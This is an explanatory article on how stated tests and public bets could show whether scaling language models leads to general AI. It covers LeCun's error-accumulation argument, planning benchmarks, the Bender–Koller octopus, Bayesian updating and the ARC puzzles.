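# What Would Prove Them Wrong: Stated Tests and Public Bets on Whether Scaling Reaches General AI

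## The scaling claim and what makes a test of it decisive

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that more computing power, more data and larger models will carry present methods of artificial intelligence (AI) to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual tasks. The claim became prominent with large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. This first and largest stage of their training is called pretraining. In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, an LLM 117 times the size of its predecessor. GPT-3 could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, though nobody had designed it to. Many researchers had expected the returns to size to shrink by then. Supporters of the hypothesis took GPT-3 as a reason to scale further. Critics answered that a better LLM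 still only predicts text, and that general intelligence needs new ideas.

The argument over scaling has lasted partly because the two sides make many of the same predictions, including that larger models will do better on most tests. To learn who is right, someone has to name in advance a result that only one side expects. Researchers, executives and commentators have done so, some with money at stake. How much a test can settle depends as much on how the claim is worded as on how the test is.

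### The strong form and the weak form

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay on GPT-3, the pseudonymous writer Gwern separates a strong version of the scaling claim from a weak one. In the strong version, little besides scale is needed. Once engineers have a network design that they can keep enlarging, more sophisticated behaviour emerges as the network grows, much as a human brain looks like a scaled-up primate brain. In the weak version, scale is the main driver, but researchers must also find new methods. Gwern attributed a version of this weaker claim to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, whose researchers expected to invent the parts of a mind one at a time, each large and expensive, before putting them together.

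Suppose a laboratory trains a model with a hundred times the computing power of any before it, using the same methods, and the model still loses track of any project that lasts more than a week. Another group then adds a new kind of memory to a model no larger, and that model can keep track of such projects. These results would be strong evidence against the strong form of the scaling claim. They would, if anything, support the weak form, since a very large model plus one new idea was enough.

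Ilya Sutskever has taken roughly this position. Gwern's essay lists Sutskever, then at OpenAI, among the firmest believers in the scaling hypothesis. The Decoder (2025) reported that in November 2025 Sutskever said scaling current technology would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing. Both further gains from scale and a plateau would be consistent with this view.

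The weak form is much harder to refute, because its holder can always reply that the missing method is still to come. It would be weakened if a small, cheap system reached general ability, or if many years of growth in both scale and methods brought no progress towards it, but neither test has a deadline.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, also use the labels "weak" and "strong", but for a different split. Their weak hypothesis is that loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts data it has not seen, falls as a power law of computing power, $L = aC^{-k}$, where $C$ is the computing power used in training and $a$ is a constant. An early study across several kinds of task found values of $k$ between 0.07 and 0.35. With $k = 0.1$, ten times the computing power cuts the loss by about a fifth. Finding that the curve goes flat would refute this hypothesis.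 Their strong hypothesis is that new abilities emerge as loss falls, and they argue that nobody can refute it as it stands. Its proponents describe the new abilities as sudden and unpredictable, so the hypothesis does not rule out any result.

Gwern's own arithmetic shows the gap between loss and ability. One published formula gives a loss of about 1.73 for GPT-3 and about 1.24 for a model with a thousand times the computing power, but Gwern wrote "I don't know" about what the larger model would be able to do. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin therefore want proponents to register in advance which abilities they expect and at what scale. Their objection is a good one against "new abilities will emerge", but it has much less force against "a scaled-up model will pass this exam by 2030", which can turn out false.

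### What counts as scaling

In 2020 scaling meant doing the same text-prediction training with larger models, more data and more computing power. Developers have since added reward training, which gives a model credit for correct results and teaches it to work through a problem at length before answering. The resulting reasoning models can also use more computing power on each answer. The harness, the software that feeds a model its task, can supply memory, a web browser or a way to run code. All of these can grow, and it is not obvious which of them the hypothesis was meant to cover.

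On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel told Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, that the public could watch pretraining loss improve across many orders of magnitude of computing power, but that reward training has no publicly known scaling law. He asked, "What is the scaling hypothesis at this point?" Amodei answered that he still held the hypothesis he had in 2017, when he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", and that the document was not specifically about language models.

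So Amodei can fairly claim that large-scale reward training fits what he meant all along, but under such a broad definition, fewer failures can count against the scaling claim. If every purely pretrained model fails a test that a reasoning model then passes, the result refutes the strong form of the claim if scaling means pretraining, but supports it if scaling means putting more computing power into whatever general learning method works. Test writers can avoid this dispute by stating which inputs may grow and which changes would count as a new method.

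### What a criterion needs

A refutation criterion is an observation that someone says in advance would count against their own view. It is useful only if people who disagree about AI would still agree on whether it had occurred. This requires a measure, a threshold, a date, a judge, and rules about cost and leaked test material. In 2022, Barnett and Besiroglu's *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* set out most of these for a bet, along with a procedure for disputes.

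The measure is nearly always a proxy for general intelligence, and proxies that work for people may not work for machines. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin give IQ tests as an example. Commentators reported in 2024 that some LLMs had IQs of 100 or 150. People who do well on one part of an IQ test tend to do well on the others, which is the reason for thinking that the tests measure a general ability. The models' scores lacked that pattern, so an IQ score did not mean the same thing for them as it does for a person.

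A threshold can mislead even when the measure is sound. Suppose an exam question takes ten steps and earns credit only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time earns credit on 11% of such questions; at 90% it earns credit on 35%, at 95% on 60%, and at 99% on 90%. Steady progress on the steps looks like a sudden leap in exam scores, so someone who extrapolates from the scores alone will badly misjudge when a model will reach the threshold. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, drawing on work by Schaeffer and colleagues, suggest that some reports of "emergent" abilities arise this way.

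A prediction that AI will do something can't be proved wrong unless it has a deadline, because it could always still happen. For the same reason, a prediction that AI will never do something can't be proved right, though one success would refute it. A deadline solves both problems if someone neutral judges what has happened by then. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a bet with a deadline but no neutral judge. The economist Bryan Caplan, who doubts that AI will do anything dramatic soon, made the bet with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if the world economy has gone through certain dramatic changes by the end of 2044, and Caplan himself judges whether it plausibly has. Karnofsky evidently trusts Caplan to judge honestly, but an onlooker who knows neither man has less basis for that trust.

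Cost matters because a reasoning model can often raise its score by working longer or trying many answers, so a pass that costs thousands of dollars a question may reflect search more than understanding. Leaks matter because LLMs train on much of the public internet, where test questions often appear with their answers. A model trained on the answers can pass without the ability the test was meant to detect.

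### How far a result should move belief

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, but it could only play chess. Success at chess is therefore almost no evidence of general intelligence. Failure would count heavily against it, because a general intelligence should be able to learn the game once someone explains the rules. Most tests of scaling are lopsided in this way, and people often misunderstand each other because one states a condition that AGI must meet and the other takes meeting it as proof that AGI has arrived.

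Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs, makes the difference exact. When a belief is expressed as odds (the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false), the new odds equal the old odds times the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed result if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose a system will pass some test by its deadline with probability 60% if scaling suffices for AGI, and with probability 5% if it does not. A pass multiplies the odds that scaling suffices by 60/5, or 12. A failure multiplies them by 40/95, or about 0.42. Three people who begin with different beliefs end up here:

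| Belief that scaling suffices, before the test | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 4% |
| 50% | 92% | 30% |
| 90% | 99% | 79% |

One pass raises the sceptic above 50%. One failure leaves the believer at 79%, and it would take three independent failures of this kind to bring the believer below 50%. This small change is reasonable because, even if scaling suffices, there was a 40% chance that the necessary scale would not arrive before the deadline. A later deadline would make a failure stronger evidence against scaling, but it would also leave more time for someone to invent a new method, so a pass would be weaker evidence that scale was enough.

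The same calculation justifies the rules on cost and leaks. If a model that had memorised the answers could pass 40% of the time even though scaling does not suffice, a pass would multiply the odds that scaling suffices by 60/40, or 1.5, instead of 12.

When a system has a 95% chance of passing a test if scaling suffices and a 90% chance if it does not, both sides expect a pass. A pass multiplies the odds that scaling suffices by only 1.06, so it should change almost nobody's mind, however impressive the headline. Gwern complained that the critics of 2020 had named no result that could change their minds at all: "What specific task, what specific number, would convince you otherwise?"

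### Why money measures this belief badly

A bet forces a person to put a bound on a probability. Say Ann stakes $100 against Ben's $300 that some AI system will pass a certain exam by the end of 2036. Ann's break-even probability, above which she expects to profit, is her stake divided by the total staked, or 100/400 = 25%. If both care only about the money, Ann must think the probability of a pass is above 25%, and Ben must think it is below. The bet doesn't show how far above or below, so Ann's estimate could be 26% or 95%.

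The break-even probabilities change if the stakes are locked up for ten years. Grilo (2024), in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, cites a return on global stocks of 5% a year after inflation since 1900. At that rate, Ann's $100 would have grown to $163, which raises her break-even probability to 41%. Ben's $300 would have grown to $489, more than the whole pot, so he should refuse the bet even if he is certain of winning. They could keep their money invested and exchange promises instead, but then each would depend on the other to remember and pay.

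A second problem is specific to bets on AGI. Some people who expect AGI soon also expect it to kill everyone, and others expect it to make everyone rich. Either way, they would expect their winnings to be worth little or nothing, so someone who expects AGI soon may be acting sensibly on that expectation by turning down a bet.

In January 2017, Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI will destroy humanity, found a way round part of this problem. The optimist pays first, so the pessimist can use the money while it is still worth something. Under the terms in Caplan (2017), Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky owes $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI that does not share human aims has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still on the Earth's surface then.

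The bet is weak evidence of either man's beliefs. The economist Scott Sumner asked under the announcement how it differed from any other loan, and Caplan described it as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5% a year, the rate at which $100 doubles by 2030. We can't infer Yudkowsky's probability of doom from his side of the bet, because an ordinary loan would also go unpaid if the world ended. Whatever the chance of doom, someone who could borrow $100 at 2% above inflation would do better with the loan, owing about $129 in 2030 instead of $200, and someone who would have to pay more than 5.5% above inflation would do better with the bet. Yudkowsky also wrote that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view. He had lost two bets worth thousands of dollars in 2016, Caplan had won all of his, and Yudkowsky was half-jokingly trying to use Caplan's luck to help humanity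 survive.

Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a halt to AI development, has since taken the pessimist's side twice. In 2024, Vasco Grilo gave €10,000 to the campaign group PauseAI, and Colbourn is to pay back €20,000, adjusted for inflation, in January 2028 if he or any of his heirs are alive. Grilo calculated that the deal beat investing the money if at least 60% of the repayment arrived, and he expected 90% of the benefit. When commenters told Colbourn that an ordinary loan would be cheaper, he replied that banks would not lend to someone without a stable income, and that his main motive was "putting my money where my mouth is". *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) records a deal on the 2017 pattern, in which Caplan pays Colbourn $250 now and Colbourn owes him $500 in 2030. Both bets are about extinction, so if a friendly AGI arrives in 2028, Caplan and Grilo still collect even though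 the scaling hypothesis may have been right.

### What people say when a forecast fails

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political and economic experts for almost twenty years. Collins describes the method in *Expert Political judgment*, a set of notes on Tetlock's 2005 book of that name. Experts divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing ground at the next election, holding its position or strengthening it. They also estimated how likely an outcome was if their own view of the world was right and how likely if a rival's was, which gave Tetlock the inputs for Bayes' rule. When events surprised them, the experts he called foxes, who draw on many small ideas, changed their confidence by about 59% of the amount that Bayes' rule required, given their own estimates. Hedgehogs, who organise everything around one big idea, changed theirs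 by about 19% of that amount. For the 90% believer in the table, a failed test should lower confidence to 79%. A typical fox would stop near 84% and a typical hedgehog near 88%.

Tetlock also catalogued the reasons forecasters gave for their failed predictions. Some said that the event had nearly happened, or that only the timing was off. Others argued that the conditions of the forecast had never been met, that an outside shock had interfered, or that they had made the right mistake because a false alarm does less harm than a missed danger. These reasons have counterparts in AI, such as a model that fell two points short of the threshold, a deadline set a year too early, or a training run that nobody funded. When a model passes a sceptic's test, the sceptic can likewise say that the test never measured intelligence.

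Any of these excuses can be true, and each can be judged by whether the forecaster allowed for it beforehand. In the worked example, the believer's 60% already includes the chance that success comes late, which is why a failure multiplies the odds of the claim by 0.42 rather than by a smaller number. A believer who then says that the timing was off, and does not lower their confidence at all, has counted that chance twice.

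## Claims that text-predicting models cannot get there in principle

Some critics of scaling hold that a system that learns by predicting text cannot reach general AI at any size, either because of how it produces its answers or because of what text leaves out. One clear success would refute such a claim, but critics usually explain it through an example, and a machine can succeed at the example without refuting the broader claim.

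The best known of these critics is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks. He was chief AI scientist at Meta for years and now chairs AMI Labs, a start-up that is building a different kind of AI. He doubts that LLMs will match people in every domain, though he says in LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation with a Google executive, that he has no doubt machines will one day do so.

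### Errors that pile up

An LLM is autoregressive: it produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. In May 2023 LeCun published a post on why such models are "exponentially diverging and doomed". The argument is short. At every step there is some probability $e$ that the new token takes the answer outside the set of acceptable answers. If every step carries the same risk, the risks are independent, and nothing later can bring the answer back, then an answer of $n$ steps is acceptable with probability

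$$P = (1-e)^n.$$

With $e = 1\%$, that is 37% at 100 steps and about 0.004% at 1,000.

A larger model makes fewer errors, but for any error rate per step $e$ above zero, the probability of a fully correct answer still falls towards zero as the answer gets longer. The argument sets no fixed limit on length, though. The probability drops to one half at about $0.69/e$ steps, so a model with a tenth of the error rate can write ten times as much before reaching that point. Even on LeCun's assumptions, scaling fails only if error rates fall too slowly for the length of the work people want done.

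LeCun acknowledged the weak point in a 2024 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, where he called the independence of errors "a very strong assumption". Fridman asked whether the training data might pull a model back towards the truth. LeCun said it would not. He argued that developers can train a model on the questions people commonly ask, which might cover 80% of what people ask, but that the training set is a tiny fraction of all possible prompts and an unusual prompt can produce "complete nonsense". This argument differs from the formula because it concerns unfamiliar questions, which a model can get wrong in the first sentence of its answer.

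Suppose, then, that later steps repair 99% of the errors. The rate of lasting errors falls from 1% to 0.01% a step:

| Steps | No repair | 99% of errors repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 90% |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 37% |
| 100,000 | practically zero | 0.005% |

Repairing errors makes answers a hundred times longer feasible, but the curve keeps the same shape, and a long enough task still fails. The same would be true of a person who made errors at a constant rate and caught 99% of them. The formula applies equally to people and machines, so the conclusion depends on their measured rates of error and repair.

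### What the measurements show

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) formalizes LeCun's argument and makes explicit its assumption that adding tokens never brings the model's output closer to the correct one. This is reasonable if the whole text has to be right, but wrong if only the final answer matters, because a model can write a wrong intermediate result, correct it, and then give the right answer. Gwern made this point in reply to LeCun in 2023, arguing that the probability of error can go down as well as up in the course of an answer.

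Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, tested whether a small open model, Llama 3, could recover from an early error. Given the opening words "Mark Zuckerberg is the CEO of Apple", the model corrected the error and named Facebook, but in other trials it continued with the false premise. The blog post reports too few trials to estimate how often the model corrects itself, but it shows that recovery is possible.

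An older argument supports LeCun's side better than the formula does. During pretraining, a model always predicts the next token of text that people wrote. When it generates an answer, it continues its own text, including mistakes that appeared rarely or never in its training. Researchers call this exposure bias. Reward training is directly relevant because it trains the model on its own complete attempts, which includes training it to recover from its own mistakes.

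Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, attack the idea that every token carries the same risk. Drawing on earlier studies, they put the share of tokens that depend on distant context at roughly 5% to 10%. These "key" tokens are things like factual claims, logical connectives and changes of topic. Grammar and the surrounding words largely settle the rest. Their formula is

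$$P \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k},$$

where $k$ is the number of key tokens and $e_{\text{non}}$, the error rate on the others, is close to zero. Take an answer of 1,000 tokens, a 1% error rate on key tokens and no errors elsewhere. With 90 key tokens the answer is right 40% of the time. If the task needs only ten key decisions however long the text, the figure is 90%, and it stays there as the text grows.

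Arbuzov and colleagues also cite a result on voting. When a model answers the same school mathematics problems many times and the most common answer is chosen, accuracy rises by 17.9 percentage points, because different attempts go wrong in different places. Voting doesn't help when the model lacks a fact, since every attempt then fails in the same way. Arbuzov and colleagues present the two-rate formula as a synthesis, and nobody has yet measured all its quantities on one test. It therefore explains how long answers could remain reliable, but doesn't show that any particular model's do. Their account of errors also partly supports LeCun, because a wrong key token tends to commit everything after it to the same mistake, producing an answer that is fluent but wrong.

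Real failure curves don't follow $(1-e)^n$ closely in either direction. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) is a rereading of five papers that people often cite as proof of steep decay with length. One reported 59% accuracy on three-digit multiplication and 4% on four-digit. If the work grows with the square of the number of digits, a constant error rate would predict about 39% for four digits, so the true drop was much worse than LeCun's formula. A second paper tested whether models could find a single fact in a long text, and most did well up to 4,000 tokens, with no steady decline at all. In a third, on the length of task that AI agents can complete, success follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of length, which falls much more gently than an exponential. If the slope of that curve is one, the two compare like this:

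| Length of task | Constant error rate | Logistic in log length |
|---|---|---|
| Length at which half succeed | 50% | 50% |
| Twice as long | 25% | 33% |
| Four times | 6% | 20% |
| Eight times | 0.4% | 11% |

Longer tasks are harder for these systems, sometimes much harder. But the measurements do not support a single law under which every autoregressive model must collapse.

### A million steps without a mistake

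*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to beat the formula. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $D$ disks takes $2^D-1$ moves, so twenty disks need just over a million. In earlier tests, leading reasoning models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks and then failed almost completely. At an error rate of 1% a step, a million-step attempt should go wrong after about 100 steps.

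Their system, MAKER, made every move correctly, using fairly small models without reasoning training. It gave each move to a separate model call with only the information needed for that move, so no call had to read a long history. It asked for the same move repeatedly until one answer was $k$ votes ahead of every other. It also threw out answers with warning signs, such as bad formatting, on the theory that the reasoning behind them was probably faulty too.

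The voting is what defeats the exponential. If a single call is right with probability $p$, and all the wrong votes go to one rival answer, the right answer wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

For $p = 99\%$ and a lead of three votes, the chance of a wrong move is about one in a million, and the whole twenty-disk puzzle comes out right about a third of the time. A lead of four cuts the chance of a wrong move to about one in 96 million and solves the whole puzzle 99% of the time, using roughly four calls per move. Each extra vote in the lead divides the error rate by 99, so the number of calls per move only has to grow with the logarithm of the task's length. If each call were wrong one time in ten, a lead of eight would still give a 98% chance of solving the puzzle.

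This result refutes the claim that a long process made of unreliable autoregressive steps must fail. But it gives the scaling hypothesis only limited support, because Meyerson and colleagues define the steps in advance and leave open how a system could find them. Most valuable work doesn't come divided into a million small questions with one right answer each. They also present the method as an alternative to waiting for better models, while a supporter of the strong form of the scaling claim would want a larger model to do the dividing and checking on its own.

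### Planning and Blocksworld

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, centred his criticism on that missing ability. In a 2024 position paper, *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, he and his colleagues argued that autoregressive LLMs cannot plan or check their own plans "by themselves". They say an LLM retrieves something close to what it has seen in training. It may suggest a good plan, but a separate program has to verify it.

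Kambhampati's group tested the thesis with Blocksworld, an old planning problem in which a robot hand rearranges stacked blocks into a given order, one at a time. They gave models 600 such problems in ordinary words. They also made a disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, with the same logic but misleading names for the actions. A person who understood the rules could still solve it, perhaps slowly, but a system that relied on familiar descriptions of blocks would fail. This makes it a good control, because a high score on the first version and a low score on the second suggests retrieval rather than planning.

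Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati published the scores before and after reasoning models in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* in September 2024, days after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview:

| Model | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | about 35% | under 5% |
| Best LLM without reasoning training (Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters) | 63% | under 5% |
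| o1-preview | 98% | 53% |

Kambhampati's group called this "a quantum improvement" but also listed remaining weaknesses. On larger problems needing at least twenty steps, o1-preview solved only 24%. It recognised unsolvable problems about a quarter of the time and often produced an impossible plan for them. A conventional planning program solved everything at a tiny fraction of the cost. The fall from 98% to 24% is another case in which accuracy drops faster with length than a constant error rate per step would predict, since problems four times as long should still have been solved 91% of the time.

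Later models did better at planning. Corrêa and colleagues, in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier LLMs*, found that OpenAI's GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning problems as LAMA, an established planning program. Disguising the problems still lowered its score, though by less than earlier studies found for older models.

The Blocksworld results support the thesis fairly well if it meant that pretraining alone gives a model no general ability to plan. Over several years, larger models scored higher on the familiar version of the test but stayed near zero on the disguised version until a new kind of training raised those scores. Kambhampati and his colleagues called o1-preview a "large reasoning model" to mark the change.

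If the claim was about autoregressive models, it has fared badly. In January 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model, along with its method. R1 is an ordinary autoregressive network with large-scale reward training, and it writes one long chain of tokens with no separate search program. Planning seems to have gone from failure to success because the training changed, while the way the network produces answers stayed the same.

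LeCun has answered the same objection similarly. He told Manyika that "there's no search in a pure LLM", and that systems which generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best are "no longer pure LLMs". This is a fair description of those systems, but it doesn't fit R1 very well, because R1 tries an approach, abandons it and tries another within a single answer, and nothing outside the network chooses between them. R1 therefore counts as a pure LLM unless LeCun's definition also excludes reward training, in which case his claim concerns a kind of model that the leading laboratories no longer release as their best.

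### Meaning and form

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, both linguists who work on computing, published *Climbing towards NLU* in July 2020. They define form as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between those forms and what speakers intend to communicate about the world. They argue that a system that learns only from form has no way to learn meaning, because its training data never includes what speakers intend.

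Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with an octopus. Two people on separate islands talk by telegraph through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus that has never seen an island taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns of the messages, and eventually cuts in and impersonates one of the speakers. It can keep up small talk. Then the person on the other island sends an urgent message saying that a bear is attacking and asking what to do with only some sticks to hand. Bender and Koller say the octopus would have nothing useful to offer, because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

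They put the bear message to GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, and printed its poor replies in an appendix. They also made a claim more specific than most critics of scaling have made. When GPT-2 failed to complete "Three plus five equals", they wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model that learns only by predicting text.

The arithmetic claim was already false by the time the paper appeared at its conference. In late May OpenAI had reported that GPT-3, which learned only by predicting text, added two-digit numbers correctly in every test problem and three-digit numbers 80% of the time, after seeing some worked examples in the prompt. The researchers searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found 17, so the model had not simply memorised the answers. Gwern gave GPT-3 the bear prompt that summer and published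 replies that included workable advice, so that example soon failed too.

Bender and Koller can concede that a text predictor can do the sum and still keep their thesis. On their definition, "eight" means something only to a speaker who connects it with quantities in the world, and a machine that reliably produces the word may still lack that connection. But then the thesis predicts nothing about what the machine will write, so it can't be used to judge whether scaling will produce a system that does a scientist's or an accountant's work. The octopus story was persuasive because it predicted that, without meaning, the replies would break down when something new happened. Bender and Koller chose a sum as a case that no pure text predictor could manage, and a larger model of the same kind managed it within weeks. That should make even someone who accepts their account of meaning less confident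 that a system will fail at a task because it lacks access to meaning.

Current chatbots also do not provide a clean test of Bender and Koller's claim. Most have trained on images as well as text, and all have had feedback from people or from programs that check results. Bender and Koller never said that such systems could not learn meaning. GPT-3, which had neither images nor feedback, remains the fairest test.

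### The object on the table

LeCun makes nearly the same point about physics in his best-known example. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in January 2022, he described putting an object on a table and pushing the table, which anyone can see will move the object too. He said he believed this information is "just not present in any text", and that a machine trained on text, however powerful, "your GPT 5000 or whatever it is", is "never going to learn about this".

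People who retell the story often say the object was a phone, but LeCun spoke only of an object, and Fridman mentioned a smartphone a moment later. More importantly, LeCun's claim covers only machines that learn purely from text, so success by a model also trained on pictures or video would not refute it.

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, fourteen months after the interview. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that it handled such questions "with ease". GPT-4 could accept images, so its success might not have come from text alone. But Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), had tested an early version that worked only with text. They asked it how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail in a stable pile, which is a harder question than the one about the table.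 The model proposed laying the eggs on the book in three rows of three, to spread the weight, and putting the laptop on top of them.

Once the interview was public, its transcript contained the answer to LeCun's question. That could explain a correct reply about tables, but not the one about eggs. Fridman offered a likelier explanation when they spoke again in 2024. People rarely write down that objects move with the surface under them, but they write constantly about spilled drinks, bumped tables and things falling off shelves, and a model can predict those sentences better if it learns the regularity behind them. LeCun disagreed, answering that most of what we learn about the world as babies is not in text in any form.

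LeCun's example failed because its premise was wrong. The fact was in the text, spread over many sentences that never stated it directly. The thesis, that text carries too little about the physical world to produce human-level intelligence, could still be true. Describing how a pile of eggs should sit is very different from building one with two hands. Still, LeCun picked the example because he thought it was obviously out of reach. Anyone who took it as strong evidence for the thesis in 2022 should have taken its failure as weaker evidence against the thesis, because a true thesis can have a badly chosen example.

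### LeCun's position in 2026

LeCun has since based his case mainly on the physical world. On 12 October 2026, Jo (2026), in *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world*, reported him saying in Seoul that AI can prove mathematical theorems and pass professional exams, while robots struggle with household tasks that a ten-year-old can do without training. The Chinese outlet IT之家 (IT Home), in *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), reported that he also said in the talk that nobody has built a Level 5 car, which can drive itself anywhere a person could, although any teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice.

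The theory behind this is that the world is much harder to predict than language. A model can list every possible next word with a probability for each. No one can do the same for the next frame of a video, because the possible frames are endless and most of their detail, such as the texture of a carpet not yet in view, can't be known in advance. LeCun told Manyika that cutting images into token-like pieces and feeding them to a huge predictor "doesn't work that well". His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, in which one part of the network turns what it observes into an abstract summary and another predicts the next summary, leaving out unpredictable details. Astronomers do something similar when they forecast a planet's position and ignore its weather. If it also predicts the effects of possible actions, the system has what LeCun calls a world model, which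 it can use to search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal.

Sawtell-Rickson asked why errors wouldn't also accumulate under this plan, since a world model makes prediction errors too. LeCun's reply, in effect, is that the system would be hierarchical. Higher levels would make longer forecasts about fewer things, so planning a trip to Paris would not require predicting every muscle movement on the way to the airport. That might slow the accumulation of errors but would not stop it, and voting or checking might slow it just as well in an LLM. LeCun has also conceded that nobody knows how to train such a hierarchy.

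Yann LeCun's argument from quantity has weakened. In 2024 he compared about 20 terabytes of training text with roughly 1,000 terabytes that reach a child's visual cortex by the age of four. In late November 2026, as IT之家 (IT Home) reported in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), he put both at about 100 terabytes. The training text had grown, and he now assumed that the optic nerve carries 2 megabytes a second, a tenth of his earlier figure. He still concluded that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. But if the child and the model take in about the same amount of data, that conclusion has to depend on the kind of data, and the calculation no longer gives it much support.

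LeCun has also changed his view of what LLMs can do. In 2024 he told Fridman that LLMs "can't really reason and they certainly can't plan". In October 2026 the Korean journalist 박 (Park) (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, quoted him as saying that current AI replays the knowledge humanity has accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. The exception is large, and it is odd given his error argument, since proofs and programs are long outputs that one bad step can ruin. LeCun's explanation, which he gave to Manyika, is that developers can run programs and check proofs, so a model can practise on them and improve. His present view is that predicting tokens works where symbols are predictable and results are easy to check, and breaks down where the world is continuous and feedback is slow. This is more coherent than his 2023 slogan, but he no longer relies on the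 original argument, which applied to autoregressive models in general.

LeCun has offered some new evidence for this view in a study he posted with Randall Balestriero on 29 October, which Cadot (2026) described in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*. They say that a small model trained on good data represents the world better than an LLM 660 times its size. If this holds up, it counts against the strong form of the scaling claim, which predicts that the larger model should do better. But a better internal representation is useful evidence about general AI only once it lets a system do something the larger model can't.

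LeCun's comparison with children now comes close to a test that could prove him wrong. He says a ten-year-old can clear a table and load a dishwasher at the first attempt, and a seventeen-year-old can learn to drive in about twenty hours, the figure he gave in 2024. People who disagree about AI would mostly agree on whether a robot had done these things. But LeCun hasn't said which success would count against him. If a robot running on a large token-predicting model learned to drive that fast, he could say that adding cameras, reward training or a planner had made it something other than an LLM, as he does with systems that search. If a JEPA system did it first, he would be right about the method, but that would count against the scaling claim only if LLMs kept failing.

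The claim could be made specific enough to be proved wrong. The system could train beforehand on any amount of text and ordinary video, because, as LeCun pointed out in 2022, a teenager also starts with years of watching how things move. Driving practice, including simulated practice, would be limited to twenty hours, and an ordinary driving examiner would judge the result. The core of the system would have to be an autoregressive network that predicts tokens, though reward training would be allowed. LeCun would need to name a date through which he expects such systems to keep failing, and supporters of scaling would need to name a date by which they expect one to pass.

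*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that AMI Labs raised about $1 billion in its first funding round, after LeCun left Meta to build world models. That is strong evidence that he means what he says, and it is far more money than anyone has staked on a formal bet about AI. But a company has no resolution criteria. It can change its product or license someone else's model, and if LLMs learn to load dishwashers, its founding terms don't oblige anyone to say that the theory was wrong.

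## The ARC puzzles as a declared test of language-model scaling

François Chollet, who wrote the neural-network software Keras and worked for years at Google, agrees with LeCun that larger LLMs will not become generally intelligent. He went further by building a test, ARC, that he expected them to fail. He published it in 2019, before anyone had scaled an LLM very far, and has since helped to produce two harder versions. AI systems have now passed all three, or come close. Whether this vindicates scaling depends largely on whether those systems count as scaled-up LLMs.

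### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the 2019 paper that introduced the test, Chollet separates skill from intelligence. A program may play excellent chess because its programmers understood chess, or because it practised on millions of games, and in neither case do we learn whether it could pick up anything else. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Without the weights that his formula gives to different tasks, it comes to roughly

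$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of } \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}.$$

Priors are what the system knows before it starts, experience is the practice it gets, and generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond that practice. If two systems reach the same skill, the one that needed less practice is more intelligent. If a system solves a puzzle after training on a million similar ones, generalisation difficulty (the top of the fraction) is small and experience (in the bottom) is large, so the solution counts for little.

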